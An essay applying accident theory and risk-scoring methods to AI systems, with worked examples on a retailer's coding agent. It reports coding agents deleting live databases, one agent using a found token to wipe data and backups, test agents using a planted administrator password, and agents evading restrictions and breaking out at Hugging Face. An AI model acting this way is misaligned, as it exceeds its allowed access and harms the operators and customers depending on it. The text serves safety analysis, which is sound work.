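In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process she called the normalisation of deviance. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new norm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers saw and documented erosion of the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By 1986 the burden of proof had shifted from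 those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to delay.

Barkett and colleagues list four conditions under which competent people can drift without being reckless: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from those who could act on them, and regulators who have grown too close to the companies they regulate. They interpret the Three Mile Island accident the same way, because its operators had spent years handling small faults with informal workarounds.

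### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin with a failure, and so confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, illustrates the difference. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software took the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

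Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, STAMP, an analyst first writes down the constraints that keep a system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The analyst then works out who or what has to enforce each constraint, from the software up to managers and regulators. Every controller, human or automated, acts on a model of the system's current state and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model is wrong, as it was when the lander's software treated the craft as already on the ground.

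For the retailer, one constraint would be that no deletion takes effect unless a separate copy exists. Nothing enforced this constraint, because the backups were on the same server. The agent may have treated the data as test data, and the engineer believed the agent could access only test data. Neither received feedback that would have corrected the error.

Tracing an accident's causes back one event at a time usually ends at a broken part or somebody's mistake. Leveson's analysis can find a problem even when there is neither, and before an accident happens. It also covers an organisation's schedule and budget. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme to return to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because it created more rework. It also made the design much less safe. This was a simulation by the method's own developers,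 so it is better evidence that the method can reveal such trade-offs than that it prevents accidents.

### Does looking for a root cause help?

One argument against root causes is that people choose them with hindsight. At Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency flow became the famous operator error. But some Babcock & Wilcox experts had worried that leaving the pumps on would overfill the pressurizer, so the company had held up a memo against cutting the flow. After the accident, it told other plants to leave the pumps on. That advice proved dangerous when another plant followed it a few months later, and the instructions were changed back to nearly what they had been.

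Warnings also look clearer after an accident. An engineer named Michelson had described almost exactly this kind of accident in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977. Investigators asked why nobody had acted on it. But power companies were also sending the regulator about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and nobody knew which would matter.

Accident researchers also argue that removing one trigger leaves the others in place. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Perrow thinks the particular fault that starts a normal accident is relatively unimportant. Leveson and colleagues likewise argue that a system can move over the years into a state where almost any small deviation will cause a disaster.

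Studying the system does not remove the need to look for the fault. Perrow accepts that most accidents are what he calls "discrete" accidents, in which one part fails or one person makes a mistake, the safety systems respond as intended, and somebody fixes the fault. An AI accident can also be discrete. When an update made Grok post praise of Hitler, undoing the update was an obvious remedy, and the posts would have continued if the company had tried to reorganise itself first.

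Even after a more complicated accident, fixing a particular fault may be the best way to change the system. Babcock & Wilcox altered its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them much less dependent on the relief valve. The repair was meant to address the valve problem, but it also changed how the whole plant responded when the turbine stopped. The drawback was that the reactors could no longer keep running through a turbine shutdown, an ability that had saved the power companies expensive downtime.

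#### Are accidents really inevitable?

Leveson and colleagues make the more damaging criticism that Perrow treats accidents as a feature of whole industries, when they depend on how engineers design each system. He classes aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners have very few accidents and no accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation. He classes mining as less tightly coupled, yet it has always been dangerous. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

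They also quote Perrow's admission in his book that he might have judged an industry's coupling and complexity partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart can't explain the accidents, because he based it partly on them. He said somebody would have to test the scheme on other systems, using more rigorous definitions.

Part of the criticism can be answered. Perrow's theory concerns one kind of accident, so a mine where many people die in simple rockfalls doesn't contradict it. But if the theory doesn't predict which industries have the most accidents, it is of little use for forecasting totals. Perrow also thinks that designs can change. In the closing passage of his book, reproduced by CAIDA, an internet research centre, he calls for abandoning some technologies, redesigning others and regulating others. Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less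 efficient, which helps to explain why a company under commercial pressure may not choose one.

Calling an accident "inevitable" also leaves out how likely it is within a given period. If the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a single plant has about a 0.3% chance of having one in 30 years. Among 1,000 such plants, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 95%. The accident is equally "inevitable" in both cases, but only in the second is it likely enough within 30 years to be a serious concern.

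In 1981 Perrow expected about 16 further serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants over the next five years, when the plants would run for a combined total of about 400 reactor-years. That is one every 25 reactor-years. People could check this prediction if they agreed on what counts as a near accident.

### Do the theories fit AI?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* takes Perrow's normal accident theory to imply that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. But Perrow's theory concerns systems that are tightly coupled as well as complex. A chatbot that drafts letters may be impossible to understand, yet it is loosely coupled to the outside world as long as somebody reads the letters before posting them. An agent that can change a live database is coupled much more tightly, even if it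 runs on the same model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, noting that anyone who applies the theory to a particular deployment has to describe the interactions in it.

Williams and Yampolskiy expect more normal accidents because AI makes systems harder to understand. They cite a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the machines they controlled. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, but steady conditions gave it too little information to keep its internal estimates accurate. The estimates drifted until the machine suddenly began to swing back and forth. The swings supplied the missing information, so the controller corrected itself and the swinging stopped. This would have baffled an operator used to simpler controllers.

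Accident researchers are also cautious about tools that explain an AI system's behaviour. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the confusion. Similarly, a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault can delay its repair longer than a plain error message would.

Kroll and colleagues think AI is less unusual than many people in AI safety assume. They object that the field mostly tests and improves models, although a model is only one part of a system that also includes users, operators and company incentives. They cite software that American health care providers used to select patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from what their care had cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. As with the Mars lander, the system failed without any part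 breaking. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure of illness would introduce it.

Recent tests nevertheless suggest that one component can matter a great deal. In the British simulation, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra made the whole system more dangerous, although the testers had switched off classifiers that an ordinary system would include. The agents at Hugging Face also looked for a way around a restriction and asked other agents for help, which valves and gauges don't do. Williams and Yampolskiy allow for something like this by adding principles from AI safety research to accident theory, to cover the risks that come with greater intelligence and human-like qualities.

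Some AI researchers also advocate high reliability theory. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI must work together as a high reliability organisation in high-risk uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes similar habits for researchers, such as preoccupation with failure. These aims are sensible, but Leveson and colleagues found that the original high reliability organisations had the advantage of stable, well-understood technology, whereas AI technology changes every few months and nobody fully understands it.

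Barkett and colleagues argue that the same lack of experience makes drift more likely, because an industry without established safety standards tends to treat its current practice as the standard. They see all four conditions for drift in the leading AI companies, which compete fiercely, take uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from those who decide on releases, and largely write and enforce their own rules. Their historical cases are all disasters, which they acknowledge can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. High reliability researchers had the opposite problem because they studied organisations with good records. A fair test would follow both kinds of company from the start, including those that drifted without failing.

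*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends traditional risk management where harm follows a simple path from cause to effect, and methods such as Leveson's where feedback and unexpected interactions are likely. This division is reasonable, but before an accident happens, engineers have to decide which kind of system they have.

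## Scoring an AI system before it fails

A new AI system has no accident record, so Williams and Yampolskiy propose judging it by its properties. An engineer using their method lists the things the AI can affect, scores each on several scales, and rates the AI itself on four more. A set of rules then determines which precautions to take based on the scores.

### What the AI can affect

The method starts with "targets", the things the AI's output can change. One output usually has several. For an AI that runs part of a chemical plant, Williams and Yampolskiy list the signal inside the computer, the controller's electrical output, the movement of a valve, the flow of liquid through it, and the reaction further downstream. An engineer who considered only the valve could overlook the reaction. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore advise choosing targets on very different scales and repeating much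 of the scoring for each one.

### Whether people could step in

Four scores describe the operators' chances of stopping a malfunction before it does harm:

- Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect on the target. An order of magnitude, such as "seconds" or "hours", is enough.
- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for an AI whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
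- Human attention is the time per day that operators spend watching the AI when nothing seems wrong, or the interval between checks.
- Correctability runs from 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial). It is high if operators can switch the AI off without disrupting the system, or if a backup can quickly take over.

An evaluator has to read these scores together. An hour's delay doesn't help if nobody looks until morning, and an attentive trader can't stop an automated stock trade that takes milliseconds. But on an assembly line, a few seconds pass between steps and an operator can see what has gone wrong.

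People also tend to watch an automated system less closely as it fails less often, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. The driver of a self-driving car may suddenly have to steer after months of hardly touching the wheel.

### The worst an adversary could do

For each target, the engineer imagines that a hostile person has gained control of the AI and is using it to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy treat that harm as an upper limit on what an accident could do, because an accident should almost always do less harm than a deliberate attack.

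The paper acknowledges that the maximum damage an AI system could cause is very hard to estimate. If an AI controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, one analyst might put the maximum damage at a lost day of work, because a backup system would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too and the reactor core is destroyed. A third might add a failure of the containment building, which could harm millions of people. The estimates differ because the method leaves each analyst to decide how many safeguards could fail at once.

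### The two tables

The first table combines coupling and interactive complexity, the two properties in Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The two properties count equally. If each gets 0, 1 or 2 points, a total of 0 or 1 is low, 2 is medium, 3 is high and 4 is catastrophic. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the result both as the risk of an accident and as the accident's severity, so what it measures is less clear. They also admit that complexity is partly subjective, because a process that confuses a new operator can look simple to an experienced one.

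The second table estimates how much damage an accident could do and who might suffer it. Energy level is low for computers, household appliances and anything that runs on batteries; medium for transport, mining and small factories; and high for nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants. The knowledge gap is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it.

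| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The letter stands for low, medium, high or catastrophic damage. The number shows how far removed the possible victims are from the system: 1 for its operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders, and 4 for future generations. The first two columns are identical, so the knowledge gap matters only when it is high.

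### Rating the AI itself

The remaining four scales come from AI safety research and describe the AI wherever it is used. Williams and Yampolskiy reserve level 3 mainly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI about as capable as a person in all areas.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Little or none | A limited, well-understood process, as in an image classifier | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with its surroundings | Acts independently on its own motivation |
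| Goal complexity | No goals | Basic goal seeking | Forms subgoals and may exploit flaws in how its success is measured | Seeks to improve itself and can hide its goals |
| Escape potential | None | Finds unwanted behaviour that technically meets the goal | Deliberately tries to hack its environment | Has the ability and drive to break through most security |
| Human likeness | None | Surface features, such as a name | Software that supports the illusion, such as speech | People can mistake it for a human in unrestricted conversation |

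### From scores to precautions

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The time delay is very small, and observability or attention is poor | Add an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial |
| Correctability is low and the system can't go offline | Maintain a backup system that doesn't use AI |
| Accident risk is medium or higher | Reduce complexity around the AI and add centralised control |
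| Third and fourth parties could suffer significant damage | Set up an ethics committee |
| A target has high damage potential | Add conventional safeguards that don't use AI, and human oversight |
| Any rating of the AI itself is 2 or higher | Apply cybersecurity measures as if the AI were a weak human adversary, train staff in AI hazards, and create an ethics board |
| Any rating of the AI itself is 3 or may reach 3 | Cut the AI off from outside networks (an "air gap"), control how people interact with it, and consult AI safety experts and an ethics board |

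The precautions depend on how much harm the system could cause as well as on how advanced its AI is. A welding robot has a simple control system, but factories surround it with several layers of protection because it could badly injure someone.

Williams and Yampolskiy accept Perrow's view that centralised control makes a system less complex but more tightly coupled. In the first table, one step down in complexity and one step up in coupling cancel out. An engineer who follows the rule on complexity may therefore do a lot of work without changing the score, unless the new control leaves the coupling as it was.

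### Microsoft's chatbot Tay

Williams and Yampolskiy apply the method to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for light conversation with the public. Users manipulated it into posting hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline permanently. They consider only one target, writing tweets.

| Property | Score for Tay |
|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds |
| Observability | 1 |
| Human attention | Minutes |
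| Correctability | 2 |
| Maximum damage | Loss of reputation |
| High coupling, complex interactions | Catastrophic |
| Low energy, medium knowledge gap | L2 |
| Autonomy | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 1 |
| Escape potential | 0 |
| Human likeness | 2 |

The short delay and poor observability are reasons for oversight. Tay already had scripted answers for some controversial topics, but Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that a person should also have checked every tweet before it was posted. This would have made the complexity manageable too, because a skilled human can read social situations much more easily than Tay could. The ratings of 2 for autonomy and human likeness are reasons for an ethics board, which might have foreseen the public relations disaster.

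Checking every one of Tay's tweets would very probably have kept the hate speech from the public, but the case is not evidence that the method can predict accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy scored Tay years after it failed and relied partly on that failure. For example, they rated its observability as low because Microsoft's engineers didn't notice the problem in time. The "catastrophic" result also comes mostly from the social network, so any chatbot that talks freely with strangers there would get it, even one that never causes trouble.

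### The coding agent and the live database

Companies give coding agents dangerous access to databases. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off human approval for each command because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held passwords for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The company lost nothing because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but on a different task the agents could have deleted data the company needed.

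The scores below are a new example based on the online retailer whose agent deleted its customers' orders. Williams and Yampolskiy didn't score a coding agent.

At first the agent can write to the live database. Its commands take effect within seconds, and nobody checks them until morning. Observability is perhaps 2, since an engineer could read the agent's log but it doesn't reliably explain why the agent chose a command. A hostile person with the agent's access could destroy the orders and leak the customers' details, at a cost of, say, $500,000. Coupling is high because the website, the payment system and the warehouse all use the database directly. The interactions are complex because the agent writes its own commands, and one deletion can trigger unexpected changes in other tables. Together, these conditions give a catastrophic result.

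The company then moves the agent to an isolated copy of the database with invented customer records. The agent can still do unpredictable things, but they affect nothing outside the copy, so coupling is low and the result falls to medium. Finally, the company limits the agent to a short list of commands. This reduces the complexity of its interactions to moderate, and the result falls to low.

The agent scores 2 for autonomy, goal complexity and escape potential in all three set-ups, because the company has changed only the agent's access. Energy is low. The knowledge gap is high, since many companies use such agents and nobody fully understands them.

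| | Live database | Isolated copy | Isolated copy with limited commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | Catastrophic | Medium | Low |
| Energy and knowledge gap | M4 | M4 | M4 |
| **Precautions required** | | | |
| Oversight or monitoring | Yes | No, effects are trivial | No, effects are trivial |
| Backup system without AI | No, the agent can go offline | No | No |
| Less complexity, more central control | Yes | Yes | No |
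| Ethics committee for harm to outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional safeguards and human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| Security, training and an ethics board | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first table works well here. Isolation lowers the result two levels, while limiting the agent's commands on the live database lowers it only one, to high. The second table's result is the same after either change. It scores even a sealed test copy as M4, moderate damage to future generations, so the rules require an ethics committee to supervise the deletion of customer records that are invented.

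The low score at the end also overstates the improvement, because the old test records are still on the live server. Somebody has to run the commands there after the agent has tested them on the copy, and that step is also a target. Its coupling is high again, but the commands are now fixed, so an engineer can read them first. If this makes the interactions linear, the step scores medium, which is fairer for the whole job.

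#### A partial check

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake. Their experiment can be compared with these repairs. They develop a database tool themselves, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

In one part of the study, a script made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting too many rows, on four common database systems. No AI took part. The minimum backup recommended in each system's documentation, once set up, was enough to undo every loss of protected rows, which were the records marked in the test database as legally required.

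In the other part, small AI models did ordinary tasks that contained hidden dangers, on nine database systems without special backup. The researchers also tried giving the models only the permissions they needed to read and change data. This largely stopped the loss of original records on two systems but made almost no difference on four others, because a model allowed to delete single rows can still delete the wrong ones.

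Limiting commands therefore deserves less credit than the first table gives it, at least on some systems, and backups deserve more. If the retailer moved its backups to a separate server, the estimate of maximum damage would fall and mistakes would be easier to correct, but neither table would change. Low correctability leads only to a rule about a standby that can do the AI's work, which wouldn't recover the retailer's data. Williams and Yampolskiy do consider recovery elsewhere. For example, they suggest that email searches include the junk folder in case a filter discards useful mail. Their rules never specifically call for a separate copy of the data, though it could count as a conventional safeguard.

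The experiment supports scoring both the AI and its surroundings. With the standard permissions, permanent losses occurred in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, and in 0% to 15% depending on the database system. But most of the models were far smaller than the ones companies use for serious programming, and the backup tests used scripted mistakes, so neither result shows how a more capable agent would behave.

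#### Targets that nobody listed

A score can be misleading if the list of targets is incomplete. Kaya and colleagues describe an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent at a company called PocketOS was working on a test system when its password failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies. An engineer scoring the agent the day before would probably have listed only the test system as a target and given the agent a reassuring score.

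Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in their test database. Agents with limited permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, or 0.6%, but most agents never came across it. One model found the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. An engineer should therefore list everything the agent could reach with any password it might find, which takes much longer than listing what the company meant it to use.

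### Where the scales go wrong

#### Energy and software

Williams and Yampolskiy also score HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and turns on its crew.

| What HAL controls | Maximum damage | Accident risk | Energy and knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life support | $10 billion and 4 lives | High | L2 |
| Navigation | $10 billion and 4 lives | Low | M3 |
| Conversation with the crew | $5 billion | High | M4 |

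In the last column, life support, which supplies the crew's air, ranks as the least dangerous function HAL controls, and conversation ranks as the most dangerous. Life support gets L2 because it uses little energy and engineers understand it well.

Energy predicts harm less well for software than for a chemical plant or a train, where the energy itself does the damage. Software does harm through the things it controls and the people who believe it. Deleting a company's orders, for example, takes almost no electricity. Because computers count as low energy, an AI that works only with data will get either L2 or M4, whether it sorts holiday photographs or approves hospital prescriptions.

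The maximum damage column partly makes up for this. Four deaths plainly count as high potential damage, so HAL would need conventional safeguards and human oversight whatever its energy score. The error matters most for the ethics committee, because a score of L2 implies that bystanders are safe.

#### An upper limit that an accident exceeded

The estimate of maximum damage can also be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy put it at about $200 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. They imagined a hostile person using the robot to knock over furniture, or driving it down the stairs. In a footnote, they report that a similar robot caught the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who was in pain and had to be freed by paramedics. They acknowledge that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

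The accident was an ordinary malfunction involving no hostile person, yet it did more harm than the worst attack imagined in the paper. The paper states that the accident happened after the section was finished, but the *Guardian* article it cites is from 2015. A search of past accidents would have improved the estimate and would be a sensible first step for anyone using the method.

#### Levels that AI has outgrown

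Treating level 3 as distant was reasonable in 2021, when Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that AI systems either didn't try to escape or couldn't break out of their simulations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did break out, so their escape potential was clearly level 2 and arguably level 3.

The scale for human likeness has become outdated even faster. An AI reaches level 3 if people can mistake it for a human in unrestricted conversation, even if only by text, and many current chatbots could plausibly qualify. The rules would then require an air gap for an ordinary customer service bot, which can't serve customers without a connection. The retailer's agent might reach level 3 for escape potential, and the company would then have to disconnect it from the live database immediately, which is good advice in that case. The rule therefore needs to distinguish between sounding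 human and being able to break into systems.

Estimates made before a failure also depend on what people believe about the AI. Williams and Yampolskiy give HAL a score of 2 for escape potential after the events of the film. They think an assessor before the mission would have given it a 0, because its engineers called it perfectly safe.

### Would two people give the same scores?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether different people using this method give a system the same scores, or whether systems with high scores go on to have more accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy leave applying the method to real systems for future work.

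The paper's own case studies suggest that agreement between scorers would be a problem. Tay's potential for damage is high in the text but L2 in the table, and its accident risk is high in the text but catastrophic in the table. Tay scores only 2 out of 5 for correctability, although switching it off had no practical downside, which by the paper's definition should mean a high score. The Roomba is described as "only poorly observable" but scores 3 out of 5 for observability.

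Two studies of similar methods give some idea of how much scores can vary:

- *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) asked three senior engineering managers how well they recognised a set of agent risks from their own work. They agreed on 28 of 32 items when the answer was simply yes or no, but all three gave the same grade on only 11 of 33.
- *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compared two formulas for scoring the same agents. They ranked the agents in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", in only 46% of cases.

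Agreement on a broad category can also hide disagreement about the details. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) scored 48 threats to a system for payments by AI agents using AIVSS, a method that averages a standard severity score for software flaws with the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools. Changing one factor from absent to fully present raises the final score by about half a point. The medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two people could disagree about several factors and still choose the same band.

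The three managers agreed much more readily on a yes or no than on an exact grade. This favours Williams and Yampolskiy's three levels of coupling over the 1-to-5 scale they also mention. It also makes a difference between 2 and 3 for observability hard to take seriously. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends using its score to decide which agents to examine first and to notice when one has changed, but not to certify that an agent is safe. The retailer's scores are useful in the same way. One person scored all three set-ups by the same standards, so their order is more reliable than any single score.

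*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Testing whether the scores predict accidents would be harder than checking whether raters agree. Researchers would have to score many agents before companies began to use them, then record each agent's accidents and number of runs.

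### What a newer method measures

Several recent methods are designed for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve properties and assigns it to one of three tiers. The lowest tier calls for basic measures such as documentation and logs. The middle tier adds an emergency stop and closer monitoring, and the top tier adds outside validation and reports to regulators.

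Some of the twelve have counterparts in the older method, such as the level of human supervision. Others are new:

- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the agent's actions;
- the sensitivity of the data that the agent can see;
- the routes by which data can leave the system;
- how long the agent keeps information in memory;
- whether it controls other agents.

Reversibility is the most useful addition for the retailer. Because the backups are on the same server, a deletion is irreversible and scores 3. A separate backup would lower that score but wouldn't change the scores in either of the older tables. Scoring reversibility would also have corrected the result for HAL's life support, because nobody can undo the crew's deaths.

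An agent's tier depends only on its highest score and a separate rating of autonomy. A single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier, even if its other eleven properties are harmless. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate the lower two tiers, but it never changes the result because their rules put an agent in the lowest tier only if every score is 1.

Because of this caution, the tiers barely reflect improvements. The retailer's agent starts in the top tier, as Liu and colleagues expect of any coding assistant with access to live systems. If the company moves it to the isolated copy but still lets it run overnight without supervision, its autonomy score remains 3 and it stays in the top tier. Under the older method, the same change lowers its rating from catastrophic to medium. None of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues give as examples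 reaches the lowest tier, not even a tool that only suggests the next line of code.

The newer method is no less subjective. Under its scoring guide, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions should get 3 for that property. Yet an example agent that makes purchases and payments gets 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. As a result, it ends up in the middle tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the scales differently. They describe their scores as illustrations based on typical agents and don't compare the scores with accidents.

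It also drops some useful questions. It doesn't separately score how soon an action takes effect or how well people can understand what the agent is doing, and it doesn't require an estimate of the worst an adversary could do. A company could reasonably combine the older method's questions about timely intervention with the newer one's questions about reversibility and data.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) starts instead from what an agent can do, such as run code or manage files. The approach, developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency, links each ability to specific ways it can fail and to technical controls. One example is an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries. This gives engineers more specific instructions than a rule to "reduce complexity", but somebody has to update the list of risks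 as agents gain new abilities.

Neither newer method scores whether an AI system suits the people who work with it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that a poor fit is a major cause of harm. The study identified 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database and compared the AI systems involved with the traits workers wanted for the same tasks. Among the workplace incidents it could match to such tasks, it attributes about 83% to a mismatch, such as giving a basic system to a worker who needed a precise one.

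That figure depends on a language model's reading of news reports, including its judgement of whether the incident would have happened if the AI had had the preferred trait. Some of the mismatches may only restate the error. If a chatbot invents a court case, calling it too imaginative for legal work adds little to the explanation. But asking workers what they need from a system takes little effort, and an engineer could do it while listing the targets.

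## Learning from near misses and investigations

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

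The near miss held most of the information that could have prevented the crash, and it hurt nobody. Near misses are also much more common than accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. A hospital that studied only the incidents that did major harm would ignore more than 99% of its reports. The less harmful incidents help to prevent disasters only if they happen under the same conditions as the disasters do.

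### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known figures on how often accidents cause injuries in 1931. He estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion.

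Later researchers could not check the ratio because they did not have Heinrich's original files. A bigger problem is that people tend to forget the words "of the same kind". A worker who trips over a cable may be unhurt, bruised or killed, so a factory can learn something about fatal trips from harmless ones, but a refinery can learn very little from them about explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after operators overfilled a distillation tower. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

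The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. Suppose a company records 3,000 cases a year in which an agent edits the wrong file, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in disaster. It also records ten cases a year in which an agent finds an administrator's password, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The company should expect 0.03 disasters a year from the wrong edits and 0.2 from the password cases. If it halves the number of wrong edits, its near misses fall by almost half, but its expected disasters fall by only about 6.5%.

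### Confidential reports in aviation

After the Dulles crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report anything that worried them to it, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can penalise these people, so it has the reports sent to the space agency NASA, which has no such power and removes the names.

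With some exceptions, the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts alert the authorities to urgent hazards, publish a monthly newsletter and maintain a public database. They have received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, a cluster of reports about one airport may mean that the airport is dangerous or that its pilots are conscientious about reporting.

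American railways tried to copy the FAA's reporting system, also with NASA in charge, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be just as reluctant because they compete fiercely, already share little about their models, and have almost no staff unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

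AI companies depend less on people reporting their own mistakes, because an agent leaves a log whether or not anyone reports a problem, and software can search the log for blocked commands. But automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

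### Ranking near misses by what was left

Organisations that collect near misses soon have more than they can investigate. The American nuclear regulator had this problem before the Three Mile Island accident, when it received about 2,000 reports a year. In 1979 it started a programme to rank these events by how close they had come to damaging a reactor core.

An analyst starts with a risk model of the plant, which gives the chance that each pump, valve or operator action will fail when needed. The analyst marks everything that failed in the real event as failed and leaves the rest at its usual failure rate. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If this is at least one in a million, the event counts as a "precursor", and if it is at least one in a thousand, as a significant precursor. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which the operators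 found in time, is listed as a significant precursor.

This example applies the method to the online retailer with the coding agent, using invented figures. In one near miss, the agent sends a command to delete the live orders, and an engineer who happens to be watching cancels it. Somebody is watching only 10% of the time. In another, the agent tries 40 times in a week to open a confidential customer file, and the access control blocks every attempt. The control fails once in 10,000 attempts, and if it fails, there is a 50% chance that nobody responds to the alarm in time. The two losses would be about equally costly.

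| Near miss | Calculation | Chance of a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion cancelled, backups on the same server | 0.9 × 1 | 90% |
| Deletion cancelled, separate backups that fail 5% of the time | 0.9 × 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 40 refused attempts to open the file | 40 × 0.0001 × 0.5 | 0.2% |

Even with separate backups, the single deletion came much closer to a serious loss than the 40 refusals did, though the refusals look more alarming in a log. The calculation also credits the company for moving its backups, which neither of Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring tables does.

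Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody knows how often an access control fails against a capable agent. The agent may also learn from each refusal, so its fortieth attempt could be far more dangerous than its first. A company can still use rough estimates of that rate to decide what to investigate first, as long as it doesn't treat them as measurements.

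Gomez and colleagues include a near-miss test in their criteria for international escalation. The test is whether a narrowly averted incident reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. When an agent platform exposed its database, the actual harm was only 2 or 3 on their five-point scale but could have reached 4 or 5, and the test produced an alert. Their criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though they label that case a near miss too.

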